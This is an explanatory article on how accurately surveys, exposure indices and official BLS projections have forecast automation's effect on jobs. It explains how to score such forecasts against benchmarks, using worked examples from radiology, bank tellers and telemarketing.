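# How well surveys and exposure studies have forecast automation's effect on jobs

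## What is being forecast: tasks, jobs and displacement

Forecasts of automation estimate how many jobs a new technology will remove, and which ones. Governments use them to plan training, firms to plan hiring, and students to choose occupations. Forecasters draw mostly on executive surveys, opinion polls, and indices that score occupations by how much of their work a machine could do. The estimates can span a very wide range. Wolters (2020) recounts in *Robots, Automation, and Employment* that in 2017 the consultancy McKinsey estimated automation would eliminate between 10 million and 800 million jobs worldwide by 2030. Forecasters disagree partly about the machines themselves, but a good deal of the disagreement arises because they count different things and call them all "jobs at risk".

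Such forecasts come in waves. In the 1950s and 1960s some observers expected computers and industrial automation to cause massive job losses. The US Congress held hearings, a presidential commission produced a multivolume report, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency that counts and projects American jobs, ran its own studies. Interest faded in the late 1960s, when growth picked up and unemployment fell to 3.5%. The worry returned in the late 1980s, when economists blamed the spread of microcomputers for falling demand for less-skilled workers. Machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules, revived the worry again after 2013, when Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford classed 47% of US jobs as at high risk of automation. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the concern has been generative AI, software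 that produces text, code and images on request. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that within five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%.

### The basic terms

A task is one of the activities that make up an occupation. A radiologist's tasks include reading scans, checking them against the patient's history, deciding how urgent they are, informing other doctors and signing the report. An occupation is a class of jobs with broadly similar tasks. Official statisticians keep a standard list of occupations, and in 2019 they sorted 163 million American jobs into 790 detailed occupations, half of which had fewer than about 54,000 jobs each.

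Occupational labels can be misleading. The Bureau of Labor Statistics points out that some estimates of the jobs at risk from self-driving trucks use a category of three million drivers. Only 1.7 million of them drive heavy or tractor-trailer trucks, and some of these, such as cement truck drivers, never make the long highway trips best suited to autonomous vehicles.

Exposure is the degree to which a technology could do, or greatly speed up, an occupation's tasks. One common definition for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, counts a task as exposed if access to the model would at least halve the time a person needs for it. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the Chicago economist Alex Imas complains that people who hear that a job is "80% exposed" imagine 80% of it disappearing. The definition includes that case, but also one where a worker keeps the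 job and gets twice as much done in a day.

Displacement is the loss of particular jobs because a technology does the work, whether or not other jobs appear. Net employment is total jobs after counting losses and gains. Suppose a warehouse operator installs robots, cuts 100 pickers and hires 30 technicians, while its cheaper deliveries lead online shops to take on 90 people. Displacement is 100, and net employment rises by 20. The pickers may still fare badly. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) writes that automation might not cause mass unemployment but may well force workers to make disruptive moves to new industries and occupations.

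Official statistics show how the number of jobs in an occupation changed between two dates, but displacement has to be estimated, because it depends on how many jobs there would have been without the technology. Occupations also shrink because of imports, recessions and changes in taste.

### Four questions, often treated as one

Journalists, and sometimes forecasters, confuse what a technology could automate with what firms will automate, which occupations will shrink, and whether total employment will fall. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats exposure, adoption, task reassignment and employment change as separate stages. Evidence about an early stage is not enough to establish what will happen at a later one.

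A technology's technical potential is what it could do if everyone used it wherever it works, whatever the cost or delay. McKinsey's researchers estimated this by breaking some 2,000 work activities into 18 capabilities, such as understanding natural language, and judging what level of each capability existing machines had reached. They concluded that existing technology could do close to 46% of the tasks American workers perform. The estimate doesn't cover when machines would do those tasks or whether employers would want to buy them.

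Adoption is the actual use of a technology by firms and workers. To get from potential to adoption, McKinsey's team had to estimate how long engineers would need to turn a capability into a product, when the product would cost less than the wage, and how fast it would then spread. They allowed between 5 and 16 years for the spread to reach 50% adoption, which helps explain why the final range was so wide. Anthropic (2026) has tried to measure the gap between potential and adoption with "observed exposure", which tracks which of the tasks that a language model could in theory speed up already see automated use at work. Its researchers found that language models are used for a much narrower range of tasks than they could in theory speed up.

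Whether an occupation shrinks depends on adoption and on everything else that affects demand for its work. The Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* (2025) found that the jobs most exposed to AI were concentrated among analysts, engineers and providers of professional services. The official ten-year projections show many of those occupations growing.

Adding up the occupations that a forecaster expects to shrink does not give a forecast of total employment, because the sum leaves out work that does not exist yet. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research in *AI and jobs* and knew of no academic work that systematically predicts new occupations. The median American occupation also holds only about 0.03% of all jobs, so it could vanish without visibly changing the national total. Amodei's warning about 10–20% unemployment concerns the whole labour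 market, whereas Frey and Osborne's 47% is a claim about what machines could do, although many readers took it for a forecast of unemployment.

### The three instruments

In an executive survey, researchers ask managers, usually chief executives, finance chiefs or heads of personnel, whether a technology will change how many people their firm employs over the next year or the next several. These managers make the hiring decisions and know of plans that outsiders cannot see. But each of them answers for one firm. If that firm cuts staff because customers are leaving for a rival that is hiring, the survey may record the cut and miss the hiring. A result such as "40% of executives expect to cut jobs" also gives the share of executives, not the share of jobs. If their firms are of average size and each cuts 2.5% of its staff while the others hold steady, total employment falls by 1%.

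Pollsters ask workers or the general public about the future, such as how likely they think they are to lose their job to a machine, and the answers measure belief or fear. They also ask about the past. In July and August 2026 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,250 American workers whether they had lost a job due to AI since 2023. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports that about 3%, or some 40 people, said yes. Such a question works only if workers know why their employer let them go, and it misses jobs that firms decided never to advertise.

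To build an exposure index, researchers list the tasks in each occupation, usually from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational database. Experts, or lately a language model, judge which tasks the technology could do or speed up. The researchers then combine those judgements into one score per occupation and rank the occupations. The scores are therefore based on opinions about technology and include no information from employers about their plans. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues object that the prevailing measures assess whether automation is feasible and ignore the economic, legal and social factors that determine how likely it is and how fast it comes.

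### Why automating tasks need not cut jobs

In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) warned against equating "jobs at risk" with expected job losses. Firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and new technology also creates jobs. Even after full adoption, several mechanisms can prevent the automation of a task from eliminating a job, and the largest is usually demand.

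When a machine lowers the cost of a product, competition pushes the price down and people buy more. Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, put this in one line. Let A be output per worker, p the price, and D(p) the quantity that customers buy at that price. Employment is then

L = D(p) / A

When A rises, each unit takes fewer workers to make, but this also lowers p, which raises D. Which effect is larger depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Bessen assumes the price falls in full proportion to the labour saved. In that case the number of jobs grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

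In an invented industry with 100 workers, automation cuts the labour needed per unit by 30% and the price by 20%, as it might if wages made up two thirds of costs. If the price elasticity of demand is 2, output rises by 56% (0.8 to the power −2 is 1.56) and employment rises to about 109 (100 × 1.56 × 0.7). If the elasticity is 0.5, output rises by only 12% and employment falls to about 78.

| | Elasticity of 2 | Elasticity of 0.5 |
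|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit | −30% | −30% |
| Price | −20% | −20% |
| Output | +56% | +12% |
| Workers (100 before) | about 109 | about 78 |
| Exposure | the same | the same |

Exposure is the same in both columns because the machines do the same tasks equally well. An exposure index would give this industry the same score whether it ended up with nine more jobs or 22 fewer.

The break-even elasticity in this example is about 1.6, above Bessen's threshold of 1, because customers do not receive all of the labour saving. In *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), a simulation of a labour market in which firms can hire AI workers as well as people, unemployment also rose at elasticities above 1, by 7.2 percentage points at 1.5 and by 0.3 points at 8.

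Elasticities change over time, which makes them hard to use in a forecast. Bessen estimated that the elasticity of American demand for cotton cloth fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995, for steel from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. When cloth was expensive, people bought it for a first set of clothes. As it got cheaper, they found more uses for it, such as curtains, until they had about as much as they wanted. Labour productivity in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but consumption rose a hundredfold, so the mills took on more workers. In the twentieth century, further productivity gains reduced employment. Broadwoven textiles employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports account for part of that fall. Bessen's curves fit the historical data closely, but he drew them after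 the fact. Someone forecasting the effect of AI on, say, legal services has to guess where those services now sit on such a curve.

After cash machines became widespread in the 1980s, the number of bank tellers in the US held steady for decades and then fell. Many people had expected tellers to disappear, but Fortune (2026) describes their total employment as broadly stable from 1980 to 2010. The blog Conversable Economist (2015), drawing on data that Bessen collected, attributes this mainly to banks opening more branches. According to Richmond Fed (2025), the number of branches peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000. Teller employment fell by nearly 30% over about the same period, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, which blames digital banking and mobile apps as well as automation. A forecast in 1985 that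 machines would shrink the occupation would therefore have looked wrong for 25 years and then right, partly because of technologies that nobody had in mind when it was made.

Employers also redefine jobs. In radiology, for example, software has taken over some tasks while doctors still do the rest. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review reports that hospitals now use AI widely in medical imaging but are short of radiologists, partly because the population is ageing.

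Imas explains how this can even raise a worker's value, using a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. In the model, a job's output is the quality of each of its tasks multiplied together, so doing one task badly lowers the output of the whole job. If a worker divides the day equally among four tasks and a machine takes over one, each remaining task gets a third more time, and its quality rises by a third. Output is then 4/3 × 4/3 × 4/3, or about 2.4, times the old level, multiplied by the machine's quality relative to the worker's. A machine half as good as the worker would therefore still raise output.

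The model implies a much greater risk of displacement for jobs with few tasks. Once a machine can drive, it can do most of a long-haul trucker's job, and the employer who buys the machine saves the whole wage. Imas therefore thinks a truck driver with a moderate exposure score may be at greater risk than a management consultant with a high one.

When firms need fewer people, they often reduce staff by attrition, leaving posts empty when workers quit or retire. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 44,700 fewer tellers between 2025 and 2035, a fall of 13%, but also about 26,800 openings a year. Those figures imply that around 31,000 tellers leave each year and that banks refill roughly six posts in seven, so the occupation could shrink as projected without layoffs.

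When firms cut jobs through attrition, the loss falls on people looking for work rather than on people who have jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found in US payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations had fallen behind that of their less-exposed peers, mainly because firms hired fewer of them, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Reduced hiring also accounted for 13 of the roughly 22 jobs lost in the low-elasticity runs of *Displacement Is Endogenous*.

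Population and income grow while automation spreads. A larger population needs more deliveries and dentistry, and richer people spend more on some things, such as health care, but don't buy many more fridges. If machines take over a tenth of an occupation's work while demand for that work grows by 15%, employment in the occupation still rises by about 3.5%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics accounts for this growth by projecting the labour force and the wider economy first, then output and employment by industry, and finally employment by occupation.

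Job growth of this kind is weakening as the working-age population grows more slowly. Total US employment rose by 10.5% between 1999 and 2009, but was officially projected to rise by only 3.7% between 2019 and 2029. Job growth should therefore slow somewhat in the 2020s even without automation.

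## How to score a forecast against official projections and past trends

A forecast of job losses can look good or bad depending on which count of jobs is used, which year is checked and which other forecast it is compared with. Before looking at the outcome, it is best to write down the claim, then choose the data to test it against, then a simple forecast it has to beat, and finally a way to measure the error.

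### Writing down the claim

To score a forecast, you need to know what it measures, which population it covers, its time horizon and its conditions. Headlines usually leave out at least one of these. Frey and Osborne's 47% concerns technical potential within a decade or two, so employment figures cannot confirm or refute it. In a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel tested the popular reading, that the jobs would actually disappear, as a 47% fall in the number of jobs between 2010 and 2030. Frey and Osborne never made so strong a prediction, but employment figures can show whether it is wrong.

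The next step is to put the claim on the same footing as the official projections, which cover ten years. If a forecaster expects a share L of jobs to go over T years, the equivalent loss per decade is

1 − (1 − L)^(10/T)

A 47% loss over 20 years works out to 1 − 0.53^0.5, or about 27%, per decade. Halving 47% gives 23.5%, which is too low because the second decade's losses come out of a smaller workforce. The phrase "a decade or two" could also mean the whole loss comes within ten years, which would make the rate 47% a decade.

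Other headline forecasts can be converted to rates in the same way. In 2012 a San Francisco startup demonstrated a machine that could make about 350 hamburgers an hour, and some writers came to think that fast-food employment could fall by 25% to 50% by about 2030. Over 18 years, that would be a loss of 15% to 32% per decade. Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years implies a loss of 13% a year.

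Defining the population takes as much care as defining the rate. Official statistics sort jobs by occupation, not seniority, so they don't count entry-level white-collar jobs, and the scorer has to choose a stand-in, such as workers under 26 in certain occupations. Sometimes the forecast loss is larger than the population. Handel checked a claim that one tax program did the jobs of hundreds of thousands of human tax preparers and found that the occupation had never had as many as 100,000 jobs.

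Forecasters also tend to leave the target year loose. When the BLS published its first detailed projections in 1966, it explained that 1975 stood for some year in the mid-1970s when its assumptions held. *The quality of BLS projections* (Rosenthal, 1999) defends later projections on similar grounds. The BLS put total employment 4.4% too low for 1980 and 5.6% too low for 1995, but Rosenthal, who ran the projections office, points out that both projections were within 1% of actual employment two years earlier. That comparison may be fair to the projections, but a scorer who can pick the year afterwards will usually find one that makes the forecast look accurate.

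The conditions a forecast depends on cause the most trouble in practice. The official projections assume full employment in the target year, so a recession that year breaks the condition. The scorer can decide in advance to compare each occupation's share of employment instead of its number of jobs, which removes most of the effect of a boom or slump. This is better than dropping the period, as BLS did when it chose not to evaluate its 2010–20 projections because of the pandemic's effect on the 2020 data, according to its *Methods of Projections Evaluation*.

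### Choosing the outcome data

The United States has two main counts of jobs by occupation. For the Current Population Survey, interviewers ask households what work their members do, and each person counts once, in their main job. For the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, employers report how many staff they have in each occupation, so a person with two jobs counts twice. In 1978 the employer count was about 10% higher than the household count, and the gap varied by occupation.

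A forecast's measured error can depend on which employment data it is scored against. Bishop and Carter (1991), in *How Accurate Are Recent BLS Occupational Projections?*, compared the projections the BLS made in 1981 with employment in 1989. Measured against household data, the BLS had underestimated professional employment by 1.86 million. Measured against employer data, it had made no error for professional and technical jobs combined.

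The projections include self-employed workers, but the employer survey does not. The employer survey recorded 888,000 maids and housekeepers in 2009, while the projections data recorded 1.5 million in 2008. Comparing a starting figure from one series with a final figure from the other would therefore show a large gain or loss in jobs that never happened. Seasonal work can also distort the comparison. Employment in tax preparation peaks in February and falls by 70% to 80% by July or August, but the employer survey collects its data in May and November, so it misses the peak.

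Some occupations have no official figure. The BLS does not track radiologists separately, so Handel used the American Medical Association's records of doctors whose main work is patient care. The number of radiologists rose from 28,444 in 2000 to 37,068 in 2019, about 15% per decade. Their share of all such doctors stayed between 4.4% and 4.5% until 2014 and then slipped to 4.26%. The growth in numbers supports the claim that radiologists are not disappearing, though the drop in share may mean that demand for them is growing a little more slowly than demand for doctors overall.

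Statisticians revise the list of occupations every so often, and an occupation can then split, merge or change its definition between the forecast and the outcome. The scorer can:

- keep only occupations whose code means the same thing in both years;
- add the pieces together, so that if one occupation of 100 jobs becomes two with 60 and 50, the combined occupation has grown by 10%;
- divide a merged occupation by ratios taken from an earlier year.

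The BLS used only exact matches when it scored its 2012–22 projections. For 2014–24 it used sums and ratios to keep every occupation in the comparison. The choice of method can greatly change how many occupations are scored. Rosenthal reports that the BLS could evaluate only 47% of the occupations in its 1960–75 projections and 19% of those in its 1980–90 projections.

Rosenthal thinks that changes in codes make the projections look worse than they were, which is plausible for occupations whose definitions shifted without anyone noticing. In the 1980–90 projections, the largest error for a major group was for sales workers. The BLS expected their number to increase by 22%, but it increased by 56%, and three sales occupations with changed definitions accounted for much of the error. But dropping occupations whose codes changed can also make a forecast look better than it was, because statisticians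 revise the codes partly to capture new and emerging occupations, which forecasters find hardest to predict.

### Choosing a benchmark

A forecaster who is right 70% of the time may have done no better than someone who made no effort. To find out, the scorer needs a benchmark forecast, and four are easy to get.

The crudest benchmark is the base rate, which is how often the forecast event has happened before. Handel followed 669 occupations from 1999 to 2018 and calculated how fast each grew or shrank per decade. Adding up the rows of Handel's table gives these totals:

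| Change per decade, 1999–2018 | Share of occupations | Share of 1999 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Any fall | 42% | 33% |
| Fall of 20% or more | 19% | 12% |
| Fall of 25% or more | 15% | 9% |
| Fall of 30% or more | 12% | 7% |
| Fall of 50% or more | 3% | 1% |

In this table, only about one in seven occupations, with 9% of jobs, shrank over those two decades as fast as the popular reading of the 47% headline requires the whole workforce to shrink. Large falls were also rarer in large occupations. Among occupations with more than 250,000 jobs, about 5% of jobs were in ones that shrank by a quarter or more per decade, compared with 13% among occupations with fewer than 50,000 jobs.

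The occupations with the steepest losses were unsurprising. Telephone operators fell by 90% over the 19 years, computer operators by 83%, word processors and typists by 80%, and data entry keyers by 66%. Roughly 80 occupations lost more than 45% of their jobs, for a combined loss of 4.4 million, or 3.8% of all jobs in 1999. Handel attributes most of the large contractions to older technologies, such as the microcomputer, whose effects took decades to play out. Some of these losses came from trade and offshoring, so the share due to technology alone was smaller. A stronger technology could act faster, but the further a forecast exceeds this base rate, the more evidence the forecaster should provide.

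A second benchmark is equal growth, which the BLS uses to judge its own projections. It assumes that every occupation keeps its present share of total employment, so it requires only a guess about total employment, not knowledge of technology or of any occupation.

Past trends are a stronger benchmark. Bishop and Carter measured how fast each major occupational group's share of employment changed between 1972 and 1980 and assumed that the same rate would continue to 1989. They extrapolated the logarithm of each share, because a straight-line trend for a shrinking occupation eventually gives a negative number of workers, and then rescaled the shares to add up to one. For 12 groups, the average error in growth was 6.5 percentage points, compared with 13.6 points from assuming that every group grew at the same rate.

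Bishop and Carter compare this with an average error of about 13 points in the BLS projections, which makes the BLS look no better than equal growth. But the periods differ: the BLS projections started from 1978, and assuming equal growth from that year would have missed by 20.9 points. The BLS projections therefore had 37% less error than the equal-growth benchmark, and the trend had 52% less. The trend was still more accurate, but by a smaller margin than a direct comparison of the errors would show. Its accuracy was also partly luck. When Bishop and Carter adjusted the trend for the 1980 recession, which they considered the sounder method, its average error rose to 8.4 points.

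Trend extrapolation missed the slowdown in clerical jobs that came with the microcomputer. Businesses had bought only 600,000 of the machines by 1980, so the effect was not yet in the data. Past trends could miss AI's effect on jobs for the same reason.

The last benchmark is the official projections. *Evaluating BLS Projections* (2005) notes that no other organisation had projected the same variables for 2000, and the BLS still finds no comparable projections that aren't derived from its own. So a new method for ranking occupations should have to beat both the BLS and the trend. NPR's *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026) reports a comparison of the two by the economist Maxim Massenkoff, who collected the government's occupational outlooks from the 1940s to the 1990s. The third of occupations with the most optimistic outlooks grew by 57% over two decades, and the bottom third grew by 12%.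 Past trends accounted for much of the outlooks' forecasting power, but the outlooks did slightly better than the trends.

### Choosing a score

In the formulas below, pᵢ is the forecast growth of occupation i in per cent, aᵢ is its actual growth, n is the number of occupations, and Σ means "add up over all occupations".

| Score | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | share of occupations where pᵢ and aᵢ have the same sign | size; how easy the call was |
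| Growth relative to average | share of occupations where pᵢ and aᵢ fall on the same side of their own averages | size; errors in total employment |
| Rank correlation | 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)), where dᵢ is the gap between forecast rank and actual rank | size; whether anything shrank at all |
| Average miss | Σ\|pᵢ − aᵢ\| / n | how many people work in each occupation |
| Share error | Σ\|forecast share − actual share\| | errors in total employment |
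| Brier score | Σ(qᵢ − oᵢ)² / n, where qᵢ is the stated probability and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not | which occupations matter most |

**Direction** is the most quoted score and the easiest to do well on. In its projections for 1984–95, the BLS expected only 39 occupations to shrink. Rosenthal's figures cover 348 occupations that the agency could check. Of these, 80 shrank after the BLS had projected growth, and 16 grew after it had projected a decline. The BLS therefore correctly projected at most 23 declines and missed 80, yet it got the direction right for 72% of the occupations. Projecting growth for every occupation would have been right for at least 70%.

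Scoring by direction can also penalize small errors. If a forecaster projects that an occupation will grow from 100,000 jobs to 105,000 and it instead falls to 95,000, the direction is wrong, but the forecast is only 10.5% above the actual level. Survey error alone could account for a gap that large in a small occupation.

**Growth relative to average** removes the advantage that a growing economy gives to forecasts of job growth. It also suits the vague terms that officials and pundits often use in forecasts. The 1990–91 edition of the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, the careers guide from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), described six large occupations as likely to grow "about as fast as average" to 2000. According to the BLS, two did, two grew faster, one grew much faster and one grew more slowly.

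**Rank correlation** measures how well a forecast orders occupations by job growth, from −1 for a perfectly reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. It is the natural score for an exposure index, which ranks occupations without predicting job numbers. But a forecast that every occupation would shrink could score 1 even if they all grew, as long as it ranked them correctly. R², the share of the variation in growth rates that a straight line through the forecasts accounts for, has the same weakness.

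A simple average of the misses counts every occupation equally, so a few tiny ones can dominate it. Weighting by number of jobs prevents that, but a few very large occupations, such as retail sales, can then dominate instead, so both averages are worth computing. The miss can also be measured in either job growth or the number of jobs. If an occupation grows from 8,000 jobs to 10,000 when the forecast was 11,000, the forecast number of jobs is 10% too high, but the forecast growth of 37.5% is 12.5 percentage points above the actual 25%.

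**The Brier score**, which meteorologists developed for weather forecasts, grades probability forecasts, and a perfect score is zero. Suppose 15 of 100 occupations will shrink by a quarter or more within a decade, as the base rate suggests. A forecaster who gives each occupation a 15% chance of shrinking that much scores 0.128. A bolder forecaster gives 47 occupations a 90% chance and the other 53 a 5% chance. All 15 that shrink are among the 47, but this forecaster scores 0.262, about twice as bad, because the other 32 occupations given a 90% chance did not shrink that much. The bolder forecaster is poorly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities don't match how often the predicted outcomes happen.

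Any of the error measures can become a **skill score**, 1 − (forecast's error ÷ benchmark's error). It is 1 when the forecast is perfect, 0 when the forecast is as accurate as the benchmark, and negative when it is less accurate.

### The record of the official projections

The last step in making the official projections turns employment by industry into employment by occupation. Atalay (2020), in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?*, describes it with the example of airlines. In 2019 flight attendants made up 25.8% of the industry's workers, pilots and flight engineers 16.1%, and reservation and ticket agents 13.9%. The BLS multiplies each industry's projected employment by such percentages and adds up the results for each occupation:

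jobs in an occupation = Σ (jobs in industry × occupation's share of that industry's jobs)

Higher productivity from new technology lowers the number of workers an industry needs for a given output, and new equipment changes the percentages. The analysts start from past trends in those percentages and adjust them if their research gives them a reason to.

The BLS showed by accident in the 1980s how much those adjustments and trends matter. Its projections for 1975 and 1980 had extended past trends in each industry's mix of occupations. Compared with a forecast that every group would grow at the same rate, their average error across nine major occupational groups was 59% lower for 1966–75 and 45% lower for the 1970s. Then the agency switched to a new employer survey. In 1981 it had only one round of data for most states and industries, too little to show a trend, so it mostly assumed that the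 mix would not change. Bishop and Carter found that it had expected machine operators to increase by 14%, but they fell by 10%. It had also expected professional, technical and managerial jobs to supply 28% of employment growth from 1978 to 1990, but by 1989 they had supplied 52%.

Rosenthal compared four sets of projections made between the 1960s and the 1980s and found average errors of 21% to 24% in the level of employment for detailed occupations. The later sets were no more accurate than the earlier ones, despite better data and models. Projections were much more accurate for large occupations. In the 1960–75 projections, the average error was 11% for occupations with more than 600,000 workers and 32% for those with fewer than 50,000. Projections for broad groups were more accurate still. Veneri (1997) found that the BLS had correctly projected the direction of change for all nine major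 groups for 1995 but had underestimated the size of the changes.

More recently the BLS has scored its projections against equal growth. The latest edition of its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* covers 2014–24. The table shows those results alongside the agency's evaluations for 2012–22, 2008–18 and 2004–14. The last two columns give the share error for detailed occupations, in percentage points.

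| Period | Direction right | Average growth, projected | Average growth, actual | Share error, BLS | Share error, equal growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–14 | 82% of occupations | 13.0% | 3.4% | 13.6 | 15.6 |
| 2008–18 | 78% of occupations | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.7 | 15.8 |
| 2012–22 | 77% of groups | 10.8% | 13.2% | 17.1 | 17.8 |
| 2014–24 | 86% of groups | 6.5% | 12.9% | 19.6 | 21.1 |

The 86% for 2014–24 covers broad occupational groups and corresponds to 19 of the 22 major groups. Four groups shrank over the decade, so a forecaster who expected all 22 to grow would have been right about 18, or 82%. The percentages for the two older periods cover detailed occupations, which are harder to forecast, so the rise from 78% to 86% doesn't show that forecasts improved.

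The BLS's projections of average employment growth were far too high in some periods and far too low in others, mostly for reasons unrelated to any occupation. The recession of 2007–09 held employment down in 2014 and 2018. After 2014, the recoveries from that recession and from the pandemic pushed growth to twice the projected rate. Someone who subtracted estimated automation losses from the projected 6.5% growth could have got the net change badly wrong even if that estimate was exactly right.

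Share error excludes errors in forecasting total employment. It counts each misplaced job twice, once in the occupation projected too high and once in the one projected too low, so a share error of 19.6 points means that the BLS put about 9.8% of jobs in the wrong occupation. Equal growth put about 10.5% in the wrong one. The skill scores of the BLS projections against equal growth are 13%, 7%, 4% and 7%, in the order of the table. The BLS came closer than the benchmark for 56% to 58% of occupations each time. The advantage is small but real, since it appears in every period.

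The BLS's score for predicting growth relative to average was 58% for 2004–14, 52% for 2008–18 (close to a coin toss) and 67% for 2012–22. NPR listeners heard that the BLS's latest evaluation found it right "almost 70%" of the time about whether a group would grow or shrink. But the evaluations give 86% and 77% for that measure, and the figure closest to 70% is the 67% for growth relative to average. The two measures are easy to confuse when a report doesn't name the one it uses.

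Atalay, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, used R² instead. The BLS projections accounted for 25.6% of the variation in changes in occupations' employment shares between 2010 and 2019, and 16.3% between 2000 and 2010.

When official projections miss, they often predict too little change. *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (Heppner, 2024) finds that the BLS often gets the direction right but has underestimated the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. In the most extreme case, the BLS expected the number of data scientists to grow by 23%, and it grew by 553%.

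### A worked example with 27 occupations

Handel collected examples of occupations described as about to disappear from four widely cited works, including Frey and Osborne's paper and a McKinsey report. He found 27 that BLS data could track, which together held about a fifth of all American jobs. The BLS had projected that their combined employment would grow by 7.8% from 2008 to 2018, and it grew by 7.5%. Handel concludes that the projections performed strongly for the group as a whole but unevenly for individual occupations.

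The accuracy of the BLS projections varied considerably. The BLS has no separate 2008–18 figures for public relations specialists, which leaves 26 occupations to score. Calculated from Handel's table, the average miss was about 15 points, and the BLS got the direction right for 16 of the 26. The next table shows six of them, including some that almost everybody forecast wrongly.

| Occupation | Growth 1999–2009 | Projected 2008–18 | Actual 2008–18 | Miss (points) |
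|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −36.6% | −11.1% | −50.9% | 39.8 |
| Computer programmers | −30.4% | −2.9% | −41.3% | 38.4 |
| Reservation and ticket agents | −35.9% | +8.1% | −20.5% | 28.6 |
| Customer service representatives | +22.7% | +17.7% | +32.0% | 14.3 |
| Retail salespersons | +12.9% | +8.3% | +0.5% | 7.8 |
| Heavy truck drivers | −0.5% | +12.9% | +8.9% | 4.0 |

The average miss for these six forecasts is about 22 points, worse than for the whole set, but they look excellent on other scores. The direction is right for five of them. All six fall on the correct side of average growth, which the BLS projected at 10.1% and which turned out to be 6.6%. The rank correlation is exactly 1, because the BLS put the six occupations in the right order, from customer service representatives down to telemarketers. The forecasts would have served a student choosing between these occupations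 well, but not a call-centre company planning its offices or a government setting aside money to retrain telemarketers.

The projected total for the 26 occupations was nearly right because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. By 2018 there were 353,000 fewer retail salespersons and 226,000 fewer supervisors of retail staff than the BLS had projected. But there were 321,000 more customer service representatives and 655,000 more labourers and material movers, the latter perhaps because of online shopping. Across all 26 occupations, the shortfalls and the surpluses each came to between 1.6 and 1.7 million jobs. Added together regardless of sign, they equal about 10% of the jobs the occupations had in 2008.

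Some errors cancel out in any good forecast, because mistakes about single occupations are partly random. Here, though, the errors followed a pattern. Handel separates ten occupations that mainly robots and AI might affect, such as truck drivers and cleaners, from 17 that older computing had already changed, such as travel clerks and programmers. The BLS projected 8.7% growth for the ten, and they grew by 13.9%. It projected 7.1% for the 17, and they grew by 2.7%. The total was accurate because the BLS underestimated growth in jobs that writers on automation had only recently begun to worry about and overestimated it in jobs that computers had been eroding for years.

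If every occupation had grown at the 10.1% that the BLS projected for the whole economy, the average miss for the 26 occupations would have been about 18 points, so the BLS has a skill score of about 20%. For the six occupations in the table, repeating each one's growth from 1999–2009 gives an average miss of 12 points, against 22 for the BLS, mainly because telemarketers, programmers and reservation agents had already been shrinking fast.

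The trend no longer beats the BLS on average across the wider set of 24 occupations where the two data series are roughly comparable. Its average miss is about 21 points, against 15 for the BLS. Most of that gap comes from interpreters and translators, whose numbers nearly tripled in the earlier decade and then rose by 49% in the later one. The median miss, which a single outlier cannot distort, is about 12 points for the trend and 13 for the BLS. The comparison slightly favours the trend because the two decades overlap by a year. This evidence supports relying on the trend for large occupations in steady decline, but not for small ones in a boom.

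### Do official projections lag behind technology?

Frey and Osborne object that the official projections from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) lag behind technological developments. If so, a forecast of automation could beat the BLS projections and still be poor, and agreeing with them would not be evidence that it is accurate.

BLS analysts rely on past data and adjust them cautiously, and a technology that employers have barely adopted does not show up in those data. Bishop and Carter report that BLS staff saw projecting a big change in an industry's mix of jobs as "going out on a limb", and Rosenthal acknowledges an apparent reluctance to project declines in the 1984–95 set. After the agency changed its procedures, its 1996–2006 projections had 125 occupations shrinking instead of 39. Its later projections were still cautious. Programmer jobs fell by 41% in 2008–18 and telemarketer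 jobs by 51%, but the BLS projected falls of 9% and 14% for 2019–29. Atalay found that adding Frey and Osborne's automation scores to the BLS projections explained a further 8.3% of the variation in growth between 2010 and 2019, so the scores contained some information that the agency had not used.

A forecast can underestimate job losses for reasons other than automation. BLS researchers attribute the fall in telemarketing jobs mostly to do-not-call registries and caller ID, and the fall in programming jobs mostly to offshoring. The BLS also underestimated job growth for interpreters, fast-food workers and warehouse labourers, all of whom writers on automation had named as vulnerable. Across Handel's 26 occupations, the BLS typically expected growth to differ from the national average by about 8 percentage points, but the actual difference was about 17. The BLS therefore tended to expect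 too little change in either direction, which fits Heppner's factor of two to three.

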